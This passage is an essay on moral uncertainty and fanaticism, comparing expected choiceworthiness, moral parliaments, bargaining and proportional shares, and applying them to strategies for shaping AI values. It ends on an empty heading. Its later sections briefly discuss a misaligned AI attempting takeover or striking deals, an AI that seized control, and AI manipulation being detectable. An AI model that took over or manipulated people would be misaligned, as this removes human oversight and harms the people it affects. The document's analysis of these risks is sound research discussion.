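Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. Doug shouldn't be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven for churchgoers, so anyone who maximises expected value already faces it. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem for facts will also solve it for moral theories. They also point out that Doug's case depends on how we compare the two theories. Suppose we treat lying as equally bad on both, rather than saving a life as equally good on both. On absolutism, saving lives then only breaks ties between options that involve equally many lies. With their numbers, telling the lie is 99 times as good on utilitarianism as it is bad on absolutism. Doug can therefore tell the lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

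Beckstead and Thomas show that choosing a different scale can't solve the general problem. Suppose that you maximise expected utility, that each theory you take seriously does so too, and that you always prefer an option if at least one theory prefers it and none disagrees. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small that function's weight. You will then accept an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff, even if you are nearly sure that value is bounded.

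### Why fanaticism about outcomes is hard to avoid

Whether that is a reason to give up MEC depends on how bad fanaticism is. Beckstead and Thomas begin with someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by a thousandth of its current value. Each exchange looks worth making. But after 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and they die that night.

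There are three ways to respond. One is to adopt a *reckless* theory, on which the whole series is worth accepting because, for any sure thing, a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better. Another is to adopt a *timid* theory, on which one of the exchanges is not worth making, however many years the devil adds. The third is to accept that every exchange is an improvement but deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point.

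Timidity looks worst when the payoff was already unlikely. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running, and will save 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000 lives, but the modified machine has a 1% chance of malfunctioning when it runs and saving only 999. This modification is clearly an improvement. After a thousand similar modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, but it saves nobody if it malfunctions. A timid theory can imply that the original machine was at least as good as the final one, in which case at least one of the modifications wasn't an improvement.

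Recklessness has strange consequences too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for infinite value instead, even as they become more certain that they won't find it.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that we should accept fanaticism. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Fanaticism favours the research even if its probability of success is 1 in 10^100. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study he cites, people wouldn't pay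 anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson also argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse, without assuming that we should maximise expected value. Consider the principle that doubling the value of every outcome in two gambles never changes which gamble is better. He shows that anyone who accepts this principle but rejects fanaticism must treat some tiny differences in probability as enormously important. There will be two probabilities, as close together as you like, for which an astronomical payoff with the lower probability is no better than a trivial payoff with the higher one.

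Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let what happened in ancient Egypt affect which of our options is best or accept something even more implausible. Egypt's past shouldn't affect this, because nothing we do now can change it. The argument resembles Beckstead's story about the asteroid and the distant civilisation, but it applies to people who think that value itself is linear and object only to taking long shots at it. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument against other philosophers' objections.

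### Can anything rescue MEC?

MacAskill and colleagues hoped to borrow a solution to fanaticism from ordinary decision theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that the available solutions don't work for moral uncertainty.

Total utilitarianism puts no upper limit on value, so altruists can't avoid the problem by claiming that every plausible theory sets one. They can think total utilitarianism is mistaken, but Baker doubts they could rule it out, and any credence in it is enough to raise the problem again.

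Risk aversion is more promising. Buchak's risk-weighted theory doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks small probabilities without reducing them to zero, and large enough stakes can make up for that. But we could instead convert choiceworthiness into a utility with an upper limit before taking the average. Baker tries the function U(x) = 100 × tanh(x / 100), which is close to x when x is small and never rises above 100. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one:

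| Option | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

MEC favours B, and the capped utility function favours A, as most people would.

The first of Baker's two objections is that the cap can hide important differences in the stakes. If one theory puts 100,000 at stake in favor of an option and another puts 10,000 at stake against it, the cap reduces both numbers to roughly 100. Someone with 49% credence in the first theory and 51% in the second will then follow the second, even though its stakes are much lower.

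The other objection is that someone who is uncertain about morality should also be uncertain about whether to use a cap. In the table, MEC favours B by 5 and the capped rule favours A by about 5. If the fanatical theory's million became a billion, MEC would favour B by almost 10,000, but the capped rule would favour A by the same amount as before. Someone who gives both rules some credence therefore seems to face the original problem again when choosing between the rules.

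We also cannot dismiss the extreme theories on the grounds that we know they are false. An amplified theory has the same structure and recommends the same acts as the ordinary version, so almost no argument could show that one is true and the other false. This differs from the case of a stranger who promises us astronomical rewards in return for our wallet, where we may know that the stranger is lying.

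This leaves normalisation methods such as variance voting, which give equally likely theories equal influence. Baker imagines someone who splits their credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duty to help people in poverty and Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly recommends taking it easy. Normalisation gives bowling and drinking White Russians as much weight as saving lives. It avoids fanaticism by ignoring the stakes, so it loses the main attraction of MEC, which was that it took them into account.

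### Some answers to Baker

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. With a cap of 10,000 instead of 100, Baker's utility function favours the intuitively right option both in the table and in the case with stakes of 100,000 and 10,000. Baker accepts that a different function could fix any particular case, but says the problem will return when the stakes are closer to the new cap. It will, but a cap can be high enough for ordinary moral disagreements and still low enough to stop theories with unlimited stakes from deciding everything.

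The objection about uncertainty one level up also applies to Baker's preferred alternatives, which include acting on the theory you find most likely and letting theories bargain with one another. Someone who adopts either should still give MEC some credence, and MEC could then swamp the alternative in the same way. Baker suggests that a defender of the capped rule could deny that there is any further rule for people who don't know which decision theory is correct. On this view, they should follow the correct theory even if they don't know which it is. If that answer is acceptable, it protects both the capped rule and its rivals.

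Makins proposes basing the calculation on how much we would *want* an option if we supposed that a theory were true, rather than on how much value the theory assigns to it. An altruist might accept that the whole universe would be ten times as good as a tenth of it if the linear view were true, but still not want it ten times as much on that supposition. This also removes the need for a common scale between theories, since all the desires belong to one person. But it doesn't help an altruist whose desires are proportional to the value each theory assigns, because the theory with the highest stakes will still dominate the calculation.

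According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks people who are sceptical of fanaticism should be permissive about it instead of rejecting it. On this view, an agent's preferences can be incomplete, so that rationality neither requires nor forbids taking a long shot.

If Wilkinson is right, MEC may not need a fix for finite long shots. Baker also considers this response, and warns that it would lead us to search for theories with ever higher stakes, eventually in comparative religion and mysticism. That warning is strongest for infinite stakes. An altruist could accept Wilkinson's conclusion for large finite payoffs and still not know what to do about infinite ones.

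### Which bets the objection reaches

The fanaticism objection applies to long shots at total influence, but a 20% chance isn't a long shot. An altruist with linear values who already has a substantial secured share would never trade it for a long shot, because they will give up a certain 10% only for a more than 10% chance of the whole. The devil's series of exchanges would soon end, because he can't offer more than the whole. Even someone who started with one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies could multiply their holding by ten only ten times, and would still have about a 99% chance of winning.

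The objection does apply to people whose secured share is tiny. If everyone received two galaxies, an altruist with linear values should exchange theirs for a one-in-four-billion chance of controlling all 20 billion galaxies. Many people would consider that fanatical. Wilkinson answers the objection for some long shots by arguing that if enough people take them, some will succeed. This answer is weaker here, because only one person can win the whole universe, and the winner might not share the altruist's values.

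Fanaticism about theories could still affect the 20% bet. Suppose an altruist has a 30% credence in the linear view. The bet then has the higher expected choiceworthiness if K is above about 16. There is a 6% chance that the linear view is true and the bet succeeds, so taking the bet isn't fanatical by any ordinary standard. But if K is 10^22, MEC would favor the bet even at a one-in-a-billion credence in the linear view. An altruist who is that sure value is bounded can reasonably take the secured share and treat this result as a fault in MEC.

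Some remedies for fanaticism can also change the answer. Ignoring tiny probabilities makes no difference to the running example, but capping utility might. Suppose an altruist is certain of the linear view, and full influence has a choiceworthiness of 100. If their utility function has the same form as Baker's but a cap of 10, the certain 10% is worth 7.6 and the bet is worth only 2. With a cap of 1,000, the bet is worth almost twice as much as the certain 10%. A cap therefore favours the certain 10% only if it is low enough to make a tenth of the universe nearly as good as the whole. The altruist would need some reason to set it that low other than wanting to avoid long shots.

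Fanaticism doesn't always favour gambling, either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless agents will probably come to care most about the probability of achieving infinite value. If a tenth of the universe's resources is enough to find out whether infinite value is possible and create it, a certain 10% share makes success five times as likely as the 20% bet does. An altruist who cares most about infinite value should prefer the certain share unless having ten times the resources would make success more than five times as likely.

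## Parliaments, bargaining and proportional shares

To maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC), an altruist needs to know K, the stakes on the linear view compared with those on the bounded view, and nobody has a good way to find it. Some philosophers have proposed methods that don't use K. These methods treat moral theories as parties to the decision and give each a claim in proportion to the altruist's credence in it.

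### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that someone who is morally uncertain could imagine a parliament of moral theories. In the version Newberry and Ord prefer, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, can propose new options, and then vote. They expect a lottery weighted by votes to decide the result, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. The person actually takes the option with the most votes, but because the delegates are imaginary, they can be assumed not to know this.

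Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams and favours linguine with clams, and 10% in one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry. Her remaining 20% is in a theory that forbids pork but allows either of the other dishes. Following her favourite theory would lead her to the pie, and choosing the dish most likely to be permissible would lead her to the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

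If the certain 10% and the 20% bet are the only options, the delegates have nothing to trade, and the altruist follows the view they find more likely. But suppose the altruist can divide the stake, for example by securing 2% and taking a 20% chance of another 80%. This is worth 0.18 on the linear view, almost as much as the full bet, and 0.70 on the bounded view, using the same curve as before, V(s) = 81s / (1 + 80s). If the delegates are evenly split, a lottery between the original options gives them an expected value of only 0.15 on the linear view and 0.55 on the bounded view, so both sides should vote for the compromise.

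### Bargaining with credences as weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with Nash's bargaining solution, raising each theory's expected gain to the power of the altruist's credence in it. This is equivalent to maximising

p₁ × ln(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ × ln(u₂ − d₂),

where p is the credence in a theory, u is the option's expected value on that theory, and d is the value of the disagreement point. Because the logarithm is concave, the method is averse to moral risk. It tends to favour options that do fairly well on every theory over options that do very well on one and badly on another.

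In the running example, suppose the altruist gets nothing without an agreement and can't choose by lottery. If b is the credence in the bounded view, the secured share scores 0.10^(1−b) × 0.90^b and the bet scores 0.20. The secured share wins when b × ln 9 is greater than ln 2, so b must exceed about 32%. Multiplying all values on the linear view by K multiplies both scores by K^(1−b), so K doesn't affect which option wins. But under MEC, the required credence rises steeply with K.

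However, the 32% depends on the disagreement point, and it isn't clear what that should be, since moral theories don't really negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including doing nothing and giving each theory the worst available result, and don't find any of them uniquely compelling. The choice matters a great deal here:

| Without an agreement | Can the altruist choose by lottery? | Result |
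|---|---|---|
| No influence | No | The secured share if b is above 32% |
| No influence | Yes | The bet if b is below 12.5%, the secured share if b is above 56%, and a lottery in between |
| The worse of the two options on each view | Yes | The secured share with probability b |
| A certain 1% share | No | The secured share, however small b is |

In the last row, a guaranteed 1% is worth 0.45 on the bounded view and the bet is worth only 0.20, so a representative of that view would never agree to the bet. The representative would also refuse it with any other guaranteed fallback above about 0.3%.

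### Caution about theories

These methods give no reason for risk aversion to an altruist who is sure that value is linear. Bargaining requires more than one theory, so under this approach an altruist who accepts only one should take the bet.

Even with several theories, bargaining doesn't penalize spread in outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who can give to a project that fights poverty or one that helps animals, and doesn't know how to weigh the two. Many people in his position want to split the money. Under MEC, they should usually give everything to one project if the good done is proportional to the amount given. Bargaining can justify a split, but it rates tossing a weighted coin for the whole budget just as highly, since this gives the same expected gain on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as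 happy with the coin. Similarly, on a linear view, bargaining treats a certain 10% share and a 10% chance of the whole as interchangeable.

The method can also rank a coin toss above both of its possible results. When the altruist's credence in the bounded view is about 32%, the secured share and the bet both score 0.20, but tossing a fair coin between them scores 0.23. This violates independence, as Allais's choices do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, since any method that really differs from MEC must violate an axiom of expected utility theory.

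They are more worried about how the method handles several decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. These are the values of her options on each theory:

| Option | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
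|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, bargaining leads her to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which is nearly the best result on both theories. If she considers them separately, it leads her to toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. She could avoid this in principle by planning her whole life at once, but nobody can do that, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping of decisions is arbitrary.

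Bargaining resists fanaticism better than MEC. If the fallback is no influence, bargaining favours the secured share at a one-in-a-billion credence in the linear view, however large K is. But a theory the altruist almost certainly rejects can still determine the choice if a breakdown would be disastrous on the theory they accept and only slightly worse than losing the argument on the one they reject. Suppose an altruist is 99% confident in the linear view, and no agreement would be worth −20 on that view and 0 on the bounded view. On the linear view, the secured share and the bet then offer gains of 20.1 and 20.2 over no agreement. These gains are so close that the 1% credence in the bounded view determines the choice, and the altruist takes the secured share.

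Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a form of MEC that rescales theories, as variance voting does. This form doesn't need K from outside either, and it avoids the problems with the coin and Jenny's two decisions. They thought the best case for bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism. In the 2024 version, published under the same title, they call it an open question which method is better.

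### Giving each theory its own resources

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with the intuition that James's split is right and should match his credences. They note that Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker appears to divide billions of dollars in roughly this way. In their model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other. If they make no deal, the resources are divided by credence.

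Deals matter when the representatives would otherwise undo each other's work. Suppose Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and the view that creating people is wrong. One representative would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives think malaria nets are better than nothing, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

In the running example, an altruist with equal credence in the linear and bounded views would secure half the stake and bet the other half. No deal could improve on this for both representatives, since betting more is worse on the bounded view and securing more is worse on the linear one. Here is how the result compares with the other methods if the altruist can divide the stake in any proportion:

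| Method | Secured share | Additional share, with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Division by credence | 5% | 50% |
| Nash's solution, with no influence as the fallback | 3.4% | 66% |
| MEC, K = 1 | 7.8% | 22% |
| MEC, K = 7 | 2.5% | 75% |
| MEC, K = 81 | 0 | 100% |

MEC can also favour hedging, because the first few percent are worth so much on the bounded view. But the amount to secure under MEC ranges from most of the stake to none of it, depending on K.

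Nash's solution secures less than half of the stake because it gives less to risk-averse parties, which Lloyd considers a defect in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. In one of Lloyd's examples, someone has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. If the first theory is risk-averse about how much its charities get, Nash's solution can give them only half of the money. The same effect let an altruist obtain most of the galaxies from an easily satisfied majority. Lloyd sees no reason why a moral theory should lose influence because it is risk-averse.

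Lloyd therefore uses a different bargaining solution, based only on how each representative ranks the possible deals. It also works for theories like Buchak's, which Nash's solution can't handle because they violate expected utility theory.

The representatives can also make deals about future decisions. Suppose there will be two rounds of spending, and the first matters much more on one theory while the second matters much more on the other. If the representatives split the money equally in each round, each gets a result worth 750. If each controls the round that matters most on their own theory, each gets 1,100. Deals like this would solve Jenny's problem if she could foresee both decisions. Kaczmarek and colleagues' simpler answer is that people should group together whatever they can decide now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, but it is harder to say how many future choices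 about AI an altruist can decide today.

Some choices can't be divided. If you have 10% credence that you should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, dividing by credence suggests a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three coauthors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose whichever option would be most likely to win the lottery. If the choice between the certain 10% and the 20% bet can't be divided, that rule again means following the more likely view.

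### Is moral uncertainty a special kind of risk?

Supporters of MEC say we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Lloyd points out an important difference. Someone who makes many independent bets can expect good and bad luck to roughly balance out, which is one reason to maximise expected value. But if the bounded view is true today, it will also be true in every later choice, so acting on the wrong theory is like having all 400 altruists bet on the same company.

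This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on one theory, but it doesn't show that altruists should ignore the stakes. Lloyd's method gives the same result even if an altruist replaces one theory with an amplified version that puts a hundred times as much at stake. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks stakes can't be compared between theories. For example, suppose one unit of total happiness on total utilitarianism matters as much as one unit of average happiness on average utilitarianism. Then quadrupling a population of 6 billion while halving its average happiness has stakes 12 billion times as high on the total view as on the average view. A different exchange rate between the two units avoids this result but makes the total view count for far too little in other cases.

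### Plans that are worse on every theory

Ignoring the stakes can also lead someone to a plan that every theory they take seriously condemns. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, imagines someone with equal credence in two theories who is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to, say, 60%. They will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory they now favour and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both.

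Without comparing stakes, it seems they can only follow the theory they now find slightly more likely, and choose the bold option. But they could have evaluated this plan before reading the argument. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of supporting the other, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on the first theory and, by symmetry, 3.4 on the second. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 on both.

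Gustafsson shows that following one's favourite theory leads to this mistake, and so does variance voting if it uses only the available options. Lloyd's lottery does a little better, at 3.64, but still does worse than the safe plan.

MEC avoids the mistake with any fixed exchange rate between the theories, even an arbitrary one. After an argument for the first theory, the bold option is better only if a unit on the second theory is worth less than half a unit on the first. After an argument for the second theory, it is better only if a unit on the second is worth more than two units on the first, and no single rate meets both conditions.

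Nash's solution passes this test if the fallback is worth 0 on both theories, because it then selects the safe option. But it is too cautious in a similar case. Suppose the safe option is worth 3 on both theories, and the bold one is worth 9 on the newly favoured theory and 0.5 on the other. The bold option scores 9^0.6 × 0.5^0.4, or about 2.8, against 3 for the safe option, so Nash's solution always selects the safe one. Always choosing the bold option would have been worth 5.6 on average on each theory. An altruist can therefore be too cautious by the standards of every theory they take seriously.

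They could avoid both mistakes by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no good reason to let a plan made at one moment govern all later choices. He concludes that MEC might still be the best method, even if its exchange rates are arbitrary. The altruist would then be back to using K, with a reason to pick one value and keep it.

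### Trading influence between possible universes

Delegates in a moral parliament who can trade votes across decisions might also trade them across possible universes. Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, considers such trades between universes with different amounts of computing capacity. Dai suggests that they would reduce how much we should care about astronomical waste in our universe, meaning the value lost by leaving its resources unused.

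Suppose the delegates meet before anyone knows how large the universe is. They think it equally likely that the universe is small, where full influence could create one unit of good, or large, where it could create a million. Linear and bounded delegates each start with half of the influence in either case. If the linear delegates trade all their influence in the small universe for an extra percentage point of influence in the large one, they lose half a unit in the small universe and gain 10,000 units in the large one. On a bounded view, both universes might matter about equally, so the bounded delegates would gladly accept the trade.

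If we then discover that we live in the small universe, the linear delegates have no votes left. The altruist should act on the bounded view and take the certain 10%, even if they find the linear view very plausible.

But nobody actually made this deal. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a later essay by Dai, acknowledges that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument. Once the linear delegates know they are in the small universe, they lose their influence here by keeping the bargain and gain nothing, unless the large universe also exists and somebody there keeps the other side of it. We also don't know how large the universe is, so the linear delegates would try to keep their votes on any choice that could matter enormously if it turned out to be large.

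The same kind of trade can favour gambling. Most people will never have much influence over the values of advanced AI, but a few may have a great deal. Before knowing which person they would guide, linear delegates would trade influence over most people for more influence over those few. An altruist who can shape AI values might then have to act mostly on the linear view and take the 20% bet. But if that altruist lives in a small universe compared with others that are possible, the earlier trade leads to the opposite choice.

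## What the arguments recommend for shaping AI values

Altruists who want to shape AI values choose where to work, what to argue for and whom to cooperate with. Each choice affects both how much influence their values will have on average and how widely that influence could vary. They rarely choose between a guaranteed 10% share of influence and a 20% chance of total influence.

Some strategies rely on one route to a large share of influence. Altruists could try to write a single moral view, such as total utilitarianism, into the leading AI model, or put all their effort behind the developer they trust most. Other strategies spread influence. Altruists could ask developers to give AI systems plural values, help to keep power dispersed among countries and companies, or protect a period of reflection before anyone makes irreversible decisions. They could also build institutions that make trade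 easier and threats harder, and make sure people with modest wants get what they need.

| Returns to a share | Strategy that does best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | Plural values, dispersed power and institutions for trade | The first few percent do most of the good, so having some share matters more than having a large one |
| Linear | Whichever strategy has the highest average share | The spread makes no difference, so a concentrated strategy wins if its odds are good enough |
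| Threshold, with altruists below it | A concentrated bet, or a coalition big enough to cross the threshold | A share too small to win a vote achieves nothing |
| Threshold, with altruists above it | Protecting the share they have | More influence adds nothing, and a failed gamble could lose everything |

Unlike the other strategies, institutions for trade change the returns curve instead of the share. In the earlier case, a 10% share leads to 93% of the resources if bargaining works and 10% if it doesn't, so making a successful bargain ten percentage points more likely adds about 0.08 to the expected value. Without any bargaining, an altruist with linear values would need to raise their share from 10% to about 18% to gain as much.

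The running example also gives the bet twice the average share of the safe option. In practice, concentrated strategies may have no such advantage, because the people they exclude have strong reason to resist them.

### Whose values the developers' documents serve

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. Its five organising values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

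An OpenAI model is supposed to mainly serve its user's values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the update, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It adds that if the models obeyed only instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also included a commitment that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour.

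The new version of the Model Spec keeps this approach. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what future society should choose. The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

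An altruist who wanted to write one moral view into ChatGPT would be working against all of this. Under the Model Spec, altruists instead have influence roughly in proportion to how much they use the models, plus whatever they can achieve through the defaults.

Anthropic gives its model, Claude, more of a character. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the constitution as a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and as a crucial part of training, although Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. A document about character leaves more room for moral views, so the people who write it have more influence. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) raises the concern that models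 may reflect the cultural perspectives of the people who write their constitutions.

A value written into such a document can later be cut back, or stay in the text but be given lower priority. OpenAI's update cut back earlier sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake. It also moved a principle about controlling side effects from the top level of the Model Spec to one that users can explicitly override, though Mowshowitz reports a judgement that this second change makes little practical difference.

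Future revisions could reverse the comparison between a narrow view and a plural one. Suppose a clause that gives altruists' values complete control has a 70% chance of surviving each revision, because everyone else wants to remove it, while a plural clause that gives their values 10% of the control has a 95% chance. The first clause has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten revisions, and the second has about a 60% chance. Altruists' expected shares of control are about 3% and 6%, so the plural clause is better even if returns are linear.

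### AI character as a lever

In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill argued that the character of AI systems is one of the most important and most neglected influences on how the transition to superintelligence goes. He expects AI eventually to do essentially all the work in the economy, so choosing its character is like choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, including the advisers of heads of state and the staff who run the military. Many people won't have strong views about what their AI should do and will be happy for it to guide them. A handful of people at a few companies now decide how it will guide them.

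Shaping an AI's character could give altruists more influence as people let the AI use its own judgement more often. Suppose altruists make up 1% of users and their values have a fifth of the weight in the AI's character. If the AI uses its own judgement in 5% of decisions and follows its users in the rest, altruists have about 2% of the total influence over decisions. If it uses its own judgement in half of all decisions, they have about 10%. Anyone else who has shaped the AI's character gains in the same way, including people whose values altruists would hate.

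MacAskill thinks an AI's character matters most if alignment works, but it could also help if alignment fails. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he suggests that some characters may make an AI easier to align, and that character could affect whether a misaligned AI offers a deal or attempts a takeover. An AI that did take over might also keep some of the values its developers tried to give it. This last possibility is especially valuable to an altruist with concave returns, because it helps when their values would otherwise have almost no influence.

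MacAskill doesn't want anyone to use their influence over AI values to promote a particular moral view. He prefers an AI somewhere between one that is fully obedient and one that has only its own goals. If someone brings it an ethical dilemma, it might help them reflect on their values, but it shouldn't tell them that Kant was right. If it needs a larger goal, he suggests a broad one, such as a world in which power is widely distributed, AIs are not in charge and people can reflect.

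Others would rather give AI no goals of its own. An AI that only follows instructions has no reason to seek power, and if it started manipulating people, its developers would know at once that something had gone wrong. MacAskill calls this a great argument but isn't sure it works. AI systems learn from text written by people with goals, so they may pick up a goal anyway, and giving them a broad and decent one might keep out something worse. A model trained to obey every order might also come to resemble a person who obeys every order. MacAskill considers this an empirical question. If pure obedience turns out to be safer, altruists will lose most of their ability to shape the future through AI values, and their share of influence will depend on who gives the instructions.

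### Utility diversification

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) made an early proposal for reducing the spread of outcomes. If people can't agree on one account of what they value, or aren't confident in it, he suggests combining the leading candidates in a single goal for the AI. A superintelligence may control astronomical resources, and many human values need few of them, so it may matter more that the AI gives human values some weight than that it cares about nothing else. If the other candidates are at worst neutral, people risk only "fractional dilution" of what the universe's resources could have achieved.

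Bostrom compares giving an AI a mixture of values to giving it a mixture of starting assumptions about the world. A true hypothesis that starts with a low probability can become the most probable as evidence comes in, provided it doesn't start at zero. The analogy is weaker for values because evidence doesn't make a small weight on a value grow, so a small weight is enough only if the value doesn't need many resources.

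Bostrom's formula for mixing two goals shows how much this matters. Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI maximises

U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂),

where U₁ can grow without limit, U₂ runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets the importance of U₂. Suppose U₁ is the number of galaxies the AI turns into paperclips and γ is 0.1. If a single galaxy fully satisfies human values, the AI will gladly provide it, and would give up as many as 9% of its galaxies if it had to. But suppose U₂ is the fraction of the galaxies that goes to an altruist with linear values. Each galaxy then costs more in paperclips than it adds through U₂, so the altruist gets none. They get a quarter of the galaxies if γ is 2, and never more than half however large γ is.

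The formula belongs to a fallback plan for an AI that fails to acquire human values. Its developers would also make it value something that distant alien AIs could provide using very few resources, such as a particular data file in each region of the universe. It might then let those AIs influence its actions in return, even without communication, if each side could predict what the other would do. Some of the alien AIs might use their influence to help humans. Bostrom calculates that a paperclip maximiser with 10^11 galaxies would give up 10^9 of them to get the file built by another 1% of alien AIs, but his formula gives about 10^8. If humans ended up with a millionth of that, the fraction in his example, they would still have a hundred galaxies.

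Bostrom thinks there is still a case for diversification, though a weaker one, when more of what we value is always better. Suppose we believe that the world is better the more duck-like things it contains, but don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Choosing one meaning at random gives a 50% chance of a worthless future. An AI that valued both might find something that walks and quacks like a duck, and so get close to the best result either way. It would be even better to have the AI find out what we really mean, if anyone can work out how to specify that.

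### Dispersed power and time to reflect

Some people who worry about extinction want power to be concentrated, because fewer actors could then cause a catastrophe. MacAskill told Wiblin that this view isn't insane, but he thinks concentrated power is unlikely to lead to a near-best future. Any single actor probably has the wrong moral views. People who fight their way to supreme power also tend to have worse characters than people chosen at random, and they are less likely to improve without equals to challenge them.

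Suppose 10% of the people who might end up in charge share the altruists' values. If one of these people takes all the power, those values have a 10% chance of controlling everything. If power is divided equally among them all, those values get a 10% share. The average is the same, so only altruists with concave returns have a reason to prefer dispersal. If the struggle for power filters out half of the well-meaning candidates, dispersal also has the higher average, and altruists with linear returns should support it too. But altruists who are unusually well represented at a leading AI company might have a 20% chance of controlling everything and only a 1% share if power is dispersed, so dispersal would be a large expected loss for them if their returns are linear.

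MacAskill applies similar reasoning to an international project to build superintelligence. Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but five are unlikely all to do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, there would be about a 1 in 3,000 chance that all five became authoritarian, but a 67% chance that at least one did. The project therefore needs rules that stop one bad member from taking over. MacAskill expects the members to want such rules, such as a constitution for the AI that forbids it to help any leader stage a coup. He admits a "huge tension" between opposing concentrated power and designing a project that might have to replace its competitors.

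Altruists can also try to delay irreversible decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests a temporary ban on settling space, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and international limits on computing power to slow the development of AI. The extra time would let people think about what they value. MacAskill calls the aim *viatopia*, a society that can steer itself towards something truly good, even though it isn't ideal itself.

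Reflection doesn't necessarily make an altruist's share more secure, though. Suppose the altruist's values are certain to get 10% without reflection. With it, they get 80% if most people are convinced and 5% otherwise. If returns are linear, the altruist should support reflection when the chance of convincing most people is above about 7%. On the square-root curve, the chance has to be above about 14%. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that people with enormous wealth might use it to build endless temples to a favoured god instead of promoting the good.

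An altruist who trusts careful reflection more than their current opinions shouldn't count it as entirely a loss if other people reflect well and reject the altruist's view, because that rejection is evidence against the view.

### The cooperation argument

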